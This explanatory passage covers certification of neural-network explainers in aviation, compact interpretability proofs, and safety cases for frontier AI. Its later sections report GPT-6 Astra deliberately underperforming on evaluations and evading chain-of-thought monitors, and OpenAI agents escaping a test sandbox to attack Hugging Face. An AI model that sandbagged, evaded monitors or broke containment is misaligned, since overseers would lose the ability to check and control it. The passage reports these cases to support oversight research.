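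DO-333 requires a formal method to be sound, meaning the method must never declare a property true when it may be false. Cofer points out that this requirement applies to the method, not the tool, and that the usual evidence of soundness is peer-reviewed papers. Engineers deal with errors in the tool through DO-330, for which the user's tests often suffice.

Past bugs in neural-network verifiers suggest that this leaves a gap. The pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT was in a library they shared, not in their published methods, and a user's tests would probably have missed it. A Coq proof offers more here than DO-333 typically requires, because it covers the program's algorithm as written in Coq.

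The slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) add that a formal model must be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real thing could do. This is claim 4 in a regulator's terms. A network in exact real arithmetic is not a conservative model of one that rounds, so engineers who want credit for a proof about it would need to allow for rounding. According to the slides, some testing is always necessary, however many proofs there are.

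### One explainer in three uses

As an example, take a network that looks at camera images during an approach and tells the pilots whether the runway is clear.

#### Shown to a pilot in flight

An explainer that runs in the cockpit is aircraft software, so DO-178C applies to it. Its software level depends on what a misleading explanation could lead the pilots to do. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says it will at first accept networks trained on labelled data only in components that contain nothing at level A or B. A component here includes the ordinary software grouped with the network, so the limit would probably cover the explainer too.

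A Coq proof would be strong evidence that the explainer's algorithm is right. But Coq's extraction command would generate code that runs on the aircraft, so the command would be a criterion 1 tool, with a qualification level of TQL-3 for level C software. Engineers could avoid qualifying it by verifying the extracted code themselves, but Pothon notes that engineers who don't qualify a code generator cannot claim any reduction in testing. They would also have to establish the explainer's maximum running time and memory use, which the proof does not cover.

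Time is the main obstacle for certificates. FaVeX took 21 seconds to explain one digit classification by a network with only 20 ReLU units, and an airliner landing at 70 metres per second covers about 1.5 km in that time. Checking the nine certificates for such an explanation in Imandra would take almost four minutes, during which the airliner would cover nearly 16 km. The Coq explainer would be fast enough for an engine warning based on 20 readings, but it only works for monotonic classifiers, and an image network is very unlikely to be monotonic.

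Aircraft designers can sometimes lower a component's assurance level by adding a second, independent component. EASA does not allow this inside machine-learning components for now. An onboard certificate checker could stop a false explanation from reaching the pilot, but it would probably not reduce the evidence required for the explainer itself.

#### Used offline to replace a test

Suppose the aircraft's nose appears at the bottom of every image. Engineers run the explainer on 1,000 test images and have it test the nose's pixels first. It proves that no change to those pixels, within a chosen distance, would alter the network's answer.

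If the requirement is exactly that, and the proof replaces tests of the same requirement, the explainer falls under criterion 3. If the engineers also cancel a series of test flights with a wet or repainted nose, it falls under criterion 2. Both criteria lead to TQL-5 at levels C and D, so the distinction does not matter until EASA accepts machine learning at levels A and B. The regulator would also have to agree that 1,000 images and the chosen distance cover the effects of water and paint, which qualifying the explainer does not establish.

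At TQL-5, a Coq proof cannot replace the user's tests, but the proof's assumptions help the user write the requirements. For the Coq explainer, one requirement would be that someone has checked that the classifier is monotonic.

At TQL-4 the proof would help to show that the program meets its requirements, but the software behind the proof may need qualification too. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, says that tools used to develop or verify a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 need qualification unless someone verifies their output. According to Pothon, a tool that could insert an error gets the same level as the tool it helps to build, and one that could only miss an error gets TQL-5. Coq's extraction command would therefore need TQL-4, and its proof checker TQL-5.

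If a verifier produces certificates with its answers, engineers can qualify only the small program that checks them and leave the large verifier unqualified. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a trial of this idea between 2014 and 2016. Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker (a program that proves properties of a system's design by exploring its possible states). They then studied whether a certificate checker could be qualified instead. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, the report on the trial by Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), also covers the obstacles to qualifying other formal-methods tools.

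Certificates save little work at TQL-5, because the verifier and the checker would each need only the user's tests. They save much more at TQL-4, where engineers would document every function of the small checker instead of the large verifier. But TQL-4 applies to checking tools only for software at levels A and B, where EASA does not yet accept machine learning. Regulators therefore give engineers the least incentive to use certificates in the applications they currently allow, although checking a certificate catches the same false proofs at every level.

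Another option is to run two verifiers and compare their answers. Pothon accepts two tools as "dissimilar" only if their developers took steps to prevent the same error from occurring in both, which rules out shared libraries. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would fail this test. Cofer thinks at least one of two such tools would probably still need qualification. The matter is unsettled, and Pothon says he published his own view because the industry group could not reach a consensus.

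#### Used offline as extra evidence

Engineers may also use an explainer only to look for faults, while still carrying out every test the standard requires. The explainer then needs no qualification, because nobody relies on it to meet an objective. A proof or certificate is optional, though it could save engineers from chasing a fault that exists only in the explanation.

This exemption may shrink if a regulator makes explanations part of the required evidence. The explainer would then be helping to meet an objective, so it would presumably fall under criterion 3 and need TQL-5.

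### EASA's objectives for developers and operators

EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. It defines explainability as the capability to provide "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The paper separates the needs of engineers, certifiers and accident investigators from those of pilots and air traffic controllers. Its main objectives for developers are these:

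| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | list everyone except the end users who needs explanations, and say what each needs |
| EXP-03 | choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | have the system indicate its confidence in each output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | have the system monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits |
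| EXP-08 | record the results of the monitoring |

Only the first three concern explanations in the sense used here; the rest concern warnings during operation. For example, the system should detect when fog makes the camera image unlike anything in the conditions its designers specified. A pilot can act on such a warning much more easily than on a list of pixels. But monitoring also has limits. If dirt made both of the pump's sensors report normal pressure, checking that each reading was within its permitted range would not reveal the fault.

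EXP-03 does not require a mathematical guarantee. EASA suggests local approximation, the family that includes LIME, and saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, as example methods for explaining one output. It calls them illustrative and expects them to change with research. However, the needs it wants explanations to support include the "absence of unintended behaviours". A proof would add the most here, because samples cannot establish that such behaviours are absent.

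The paper lists three purposes of explanations for pilots and controllers: helping them understand what the system did, anticipate what it will do, and trust it. Aiming only for trust is risky, because pilots, like the clinicians with the biased model, may trust a wrong prediction. The AMLAS rule, which ties such requirements to a safety outcome, seems better for a cockpit too.

EASA does not accept explanations in place of other evidence. Its prerequisite for explainability is learning assurance, which means systematic checks on the data, the training and the finished model. It also accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "black box", in which case they have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

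### Draft rules and a draft standard

The concept paper is guidance, not law, although EASA can refer to it when setting conditions for a particular project. EASA followed it with a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability, technical robustness and human oversight among the proposal's main elements.

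According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The first proposal is a general framework, and the second is supposed to connect it to the existing rules for aircraft, airports and air traffic control. As far as EASA has announced, the specifications are still a proposal.

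Industry is also writing its own standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the US engineering society SAE calls ARP6983. It sets out a process for developing aeronautical products that contain AI and getting them approved. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between 1 August and mid-September. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development.

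A company that wants to certify an explainer today has settled rules for qualifying it as a tool but only draft rules for its explanations. It could reasonably start with tool qualification, since the TQL-5 requirements are clear and require nothing from the explainer's developer.

### Proofs about a bearing estimator

EASA has also tried formal methods on a real application, a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground. EASA published the study, ForMuLA, with Collins Aerospace in April 2023.

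EASA reports that the study used formal methods, together with statistical techniques, to assess the quality of the data and to check three kinds of property:

- Stability, which means that a small change in the input does not cause a large change in the estimate.
- Robustness, which Cofer (2023) describes as how the system responds to inputs near the boundary of the conditions it was designed for.
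- Intended behaviour, meaning that the network follows rules engineers expect it to follow. One such rule might be that stronger vibration never lengthens the estimated life of a bearing.

The example rule is a form of monotonicity. If a verifier proved it for every input, and a program turned the estimate into a decision such as "replace" or "keep", the Coq explainer could explain that decision and its guarantee would still hold. The verifier would then have proved the assumption that the Coq proof leaves to the user.

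EASA concludes that formal methods can help meet several of the concept paper's objectives, but that the tools need further development to scale, especially for models with many inputs. The bearing estimator was a favourable test case because it presumably has far fewer inputs than a camera image has pixels. It also carries less immediate risk than a system that pilots use in flight. Collins had a stake in the outcome, since Cofer's slides list positioning the company as a technical leader among the project's goals. The study is good evidence that proofs can fit into an aviation process, but weak evidence that they would work for the runway network.

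A larger project, MLEAP, continued the work with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. According to EASA, the project's three test cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, helping drones avoid collisions and inspecting aircraft from images. The drone task is similar to that of the networks on which Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's certificates. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced MLEAP's final report, says the findings will support the new aviation rules.

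### SAFEXPLAIN: explanations beside a safety architecture

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN, coordinated by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, ran from October 2022 to September 2025 and covered cars, trains and spacecraft. It started from a conflict between machine learning and functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with hazards from malfunctioning equipment. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, functional safety standards do not fit the way developers build machine learning software, which also does not fit into safety-critical systems in its current form.

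The project therefore tried to change the development process, the software and the computer together. Its paper, *SAFEXPLAIN*, describes several parts of the design:

- Safety patterns, which are reusable arrangements of components, with more elaborate ones for more critical functions. In a common pattern of this kind, a simple monitor watches the network and applies a train's brakes if the network's output looks wrong.
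- Deep-learning libraries that follow safety requirements.
- Settings that make the computer behave more predictably, with statistical estimates of running time for the variation that remains.

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center adds that the design separates applications of different importance, so developers can certify each at its own level instead of certifying them all at the highest. Greater predictability might also help verifiers if the settings fix the order in which the computer adds numbers.

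Explanations have a narrower role here than in the ventilator's safety case. According to CORDIS, the project's aims include new ways to explain whether a prediction can be trusted. This aim is closer to EASA's confidence and monitoring objectives than to an abductive explanation. In the train example, safety depends on the monitor and the brakes, so a false explanation need not cause an accident if they work independently of it. But if the monitor uses the explanation to decide when to brake, the explainer becomes safety-critical, and engineers need evidence that it is correct.

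insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reported that the project released a demonstration of its open software platform in July 2025. AIKO, the partner responsible for the spacecraft, says that the project produced a revised safety lifecycle, guidelines, libraries and tools, and that the partners validated them in one case study for each field. Validation by the developers is weaker evidence than approval by an independent certifier with no stake in the result.

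exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) may be the easiest of these results for others to reuse. It describes how the intended function should work in specific situations on roads, on railways and in aerospace. A team testing an explainer for a train could run the network on situations from the catalogue and check whether the explanations change when the hazard does.

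## Proofs and interpretability as evidence about language models

The runway network has one task, and engineers can state most of what it must do. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts any text and performs thousands of tasks, so nobody can write down the right output for every input. It is also far too large for today's verifiers, which struggle even with digit classifiers.

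Some researchers hope to get further by first working out how a network computes its answers. In a field called mechanistic interpretability, they try to translate a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. A good translation might also make a proof about the network much shorter.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each item in the sequence counts towards the output. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points. On average, the models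 were right for 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

The researchers reverse-engineered one model and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head weights each number by its value, with the weight growing about 3.4 times for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers towards the output in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 20, 21, 5, 9, the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 21. Sequences with close runners-up are harder. In 20, 20, 20, 21, the 21 gets only about 53%.

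This description is not a proof, because the real weights follow it only approximately. For the proof, Gross and colleagues wrote a program $C$ that computes a number from a model's weights, and proved that

$$\forall \mathcal{M}.\quad C(\mathcal{M})\ \le\ \Pr_{\mathbf{t}}\bigl[\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{t})=\max(\mathbf{t})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of model $\mathcal{M}$ over all sequences $\mathbf{t}$, so if the program computes 0.95 for a model, that model's accuracy is at least 95%. The theorem covers every model of this design, including those that work quite differently from the explanation, so a mistaken explanation can lower the bound but cannot make it false. The Coq explainer, by contrast, can return a false explanation when the classifier is not monotonic.

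### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of this program and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. The program for the longest proof runs the model on every sequence.

The second version checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Roughly speaking, if the model is right on all of these, it is also right on mixtures of them. For example, this version doesn't need to check [5, 9, 30, 12] if the model has passed [5, 5, 30, 12], [9, 9, 30, 12] and a few similar sequences.

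The other 100 versions avoid going through combinations of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, which lets them test the worst case for a whole group of small numbers at once. When the runner-up is too close to the largest number, they count the model as wrong without checking. The table gives averages over the 151 models for some of the versions:

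| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two numbers, with two parts of the model simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

The averaging step shows how much a small algebraic change can affect a bound. Suppose a program computes a lower bound on the sum of two terms. The first term is 10 when $y=1$ and 0 when $y=2$. The second is 0 when $y=1$ and 10 when $y=2$, but another variable, $z$, can raise or lower it by 1. The sum is never below 9. If the program minimises the terms separately, it gets 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses $y=2$ for the first term and $y=1$ for the second. If it first moves the second term's average over $z$ into the first term, the first term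 becomes 10 for both values of $y$. What remains of the second term is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

Understanding the model saves the most computation on longer sequences. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running the model on every possible sequence would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The proof based on combinations of three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

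Across the 102 versions, the proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because every simplification discards some detail. But when Gross and colleagues compared models under the same kind of proof, the models that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get higher bounds. They therefore suggest using the bound to score the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats the method as a way to grade how accurate and simple an explanation of a network's mechanism is.

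The bound looks useful as a score for explanations but is much weaker as safety evidence. A guarantee of 95.31% allows up to 787,000 wrong sequences, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. A developer worried about one rare and dangerous behaviour learns almost nothing from a bound on average accuracy, because that behaviour could easily occur among those 787,000 sequences. The proofs also assume real-number arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left the difference from floating point to later work.

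### Errors without a pattern

The models compute attention by multiplying several matrices. In the product, the strongest pattern, which gives more attention to larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with that pattern therefore causes only a small error.

Multiplying out the full matrices takes time, so the researchers also tried simplifying each matrix first. This leaves a small error in every matrix, and the proof must cover the case where these errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became worthless.

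Gross and colleagues call this problem structureless noise. The leftover parts of the matrices have no pattern that anyone can describe, so nobody can briefly explain why their errors mostly cancel. For example, twenty errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to 4 or 5, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for 20. The gap grows faster when errors pass through successive layers. If each of 20 layers could at worst double an error, the proof would have to allow for one about a million times as large.

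They leave open whether the method can scale to larger models, and argue that difficulties with the proofs reflect gaps in people's understanding of the network. But they also suspect that in many cases no short explanation of the cancelling exists, and then better interpretability tools would not help. They mention replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which might work for much larger models but would no longer give a guarantee.

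### Circuits with guarantees

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that reproduces some behaviour without the rest. They usually remove parts, for example by setting their outputs to zero, and check on sample inputs that the behaviour survives. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the samples with a verifier, α,β-CROWN. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and ask the verifier to prove

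$$\forall \mathbf{z}\in\mathcal{Z}.\quad |f_C(\mathbf{z})-f_G(\mathbf{z})|\le\delta$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network's score for the right class, $f_C$ is the circuit's score for the same class, and $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every input within a small distance of three chosen images. The search removes one part at a time and keeps it out only if the verifier succeeds.

They tested the method on four image networks. The circuit sizes are averages, and the fourth column gives the share of circuits from ordinary sampling that met the condition when the verifier checked them afterwards:

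| Task | Parts in the network | Parts in the circuit (sampled / proved) | Sampled circuits that passed | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| Colour photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

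All the proved circuits passed, as they must by construction. Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the images.

The low pass rates for sampling depend partly on the test. For digits, a circuit fails if its score for the right digit differs from the network's by more than 2, even if both still classify the digit correctly. Another test only required the right digit's score to stay ahead of the runner-up's by at least half the original margin, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

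The guarantee also requires larger circuits as the distance grows. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the proved circuits for digits contained 29 of the network's 31 neurons on average, so they explained almost nothing about how it works.

Finding a smallest circuit is harder than finding a smallest set of input features, because adding parts to a circuit can break it. In one example, the output is 1 when an odd number of parts equal 1. In a circuit with three of these parts, the first copies the input $x_2$ and the other two both copy $x_1$, so those two cancel and the output is $x_2$. Removing any one part gives wrong outputs, so a search that tries removing one part at a time keeps all three, although the first part alone would be enough.

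Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must also match the network whatever values the removed parts take during normal operation. The proof assumes that any mixture of values from different inputs could also occur together in the network. Few real networks are likely to meet this condition exactly, and even the small example does not, because its second and third parts are always equal.

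The largest of the four networks has about 270,000 weights, judging by its layers, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve, but so far they have applied it only to images.

### Astra's written reasoning

Developers of large models need evidence now, and much of it comes from text the models write. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second program can scan these steps for signs of misbehaviour, such as a stated plan to cheat on a test. This works for a model of any size, but nothing guarantees that the written steps describe the computation that produced the answer.

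OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that chain-of-thought monitoring has become a weaker source of evidence. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra's model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

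OpenAI notes that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks this suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that Astra more reliably does what its developers intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

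The fall in flags is hard to interpret because monitorability also fell. If the monitors that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, a model that writes down fewer incriminating thoughts would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Checks on what the model did, such as which files it deleted, avoid this problem, but they can still mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

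OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Interpretability is an obvious candidate because it examines the network itself instead of the reasoning the model writes out. However, an interpretability finding about Astra would come without a proof like those above, and the sampled circuits show how easily such a finding can fail on untested inputs.

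Future designs may make the written reasoning even less useful. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Loops would probably make proofs harder too, because the worst-case error can grow with each pass.

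### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) focused mainly on deployment decisions, but a model can do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

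On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for this stage of training, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for such training. It doubts that they can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines do not cover deployment. They have three parts, each of which could become a branch of a safety case:

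| Part | Examples of what OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | remove flawed tasks from the training data; penalise models that exploit the scoring; track whether models recognise tests |
| Containment | have partly trained models attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, to find its weaknesses |
| Monitoring | watch agents live and pause a run automatically; store records where nobody can alter them |

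One recommendation for protecting a model's chain of thought is to hide it from the programs that grade the model during training, because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. It also conceded that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access and relies heavily on the sandbox and monitoring.

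This division of labour makes proofs more realistic, because they would cover the sandbox instead of the model. A sandbox is ordinary software, like the seL4 kernel, so researchers could prove it correct. A proof that the isolation code blocks every forbidden connection would hold however capable the model was, as long as the code ran as the proof assumes. A capable model would look for places where those assumptions fail, such as a wrong setting or an unproved network driver. Testers would still need to run the attacks that OpenAI recommends, but could focus them on those assumptions.

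The monitoring branch is more fragile because it depends on a property of the model that got worse between Sol and Astra. OpenAI seems to accept this. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. For common benchmarks, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compare across models on the same text, but it doesn't measure whether developers can monitor a model, so that evidence would have to come from the other evaluations.

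### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Other researchers want developers to aim for proof from the start. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards. They consider it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical, and argue that those systems should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

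Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, in the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least that the probability of harm is below some limit.

Suppose a language model operates the pump from the first section. The world model would be the physics of the tank, and the specification would be that the pressure never exceeds a limit. A small program could check each command against the physics and block any command that lacks a proof that the pressure stays within the limit, so nobody would need to understand the language model's billions of weights. This resembles Marabou's certificates, where a simple checker removes the need to trust a complicated program.

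Critics object that the harms people most fear from advanced AI do not fit this scheme, because nobody can specify them precisely or model the world well enough to predict them. Suppose the same language model also answers questions from the public about medicines. A specification that its answers "cause no harm" would need a definition of harm, and the world model would have to predict what each reader would do with an answer, which depends on illnesses and habits that the AI may have no information about.

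Experience with verified software supports the critics. The specifications behind CompCert and IronFleet both had gaps, even though processors and distributed systems are far simpler than human behaviour. Tests also have an advantage, since a doctor can recognise a dangerous answer without having written a rule for it in advance.

Supporters can reply that a proof can be worth having without covering every harm, and that ordinary testing cannot rule out rare failures in a system that takes millions of actions. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that research could plausibly produce such guarantees at a feasible cost, and that systems with them could remain competitive with systems without them. The supporters seem right about the pump, but the critics have the better argument about general conversation at present, because faster verifiers would not supply the missing specification.

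Developers can still narrow the claim until a program can check it. For the medicine service, they could prove that no answer recommends more than the maximum approved dose, but a smaller dose might harm a patient with weak kidneys.
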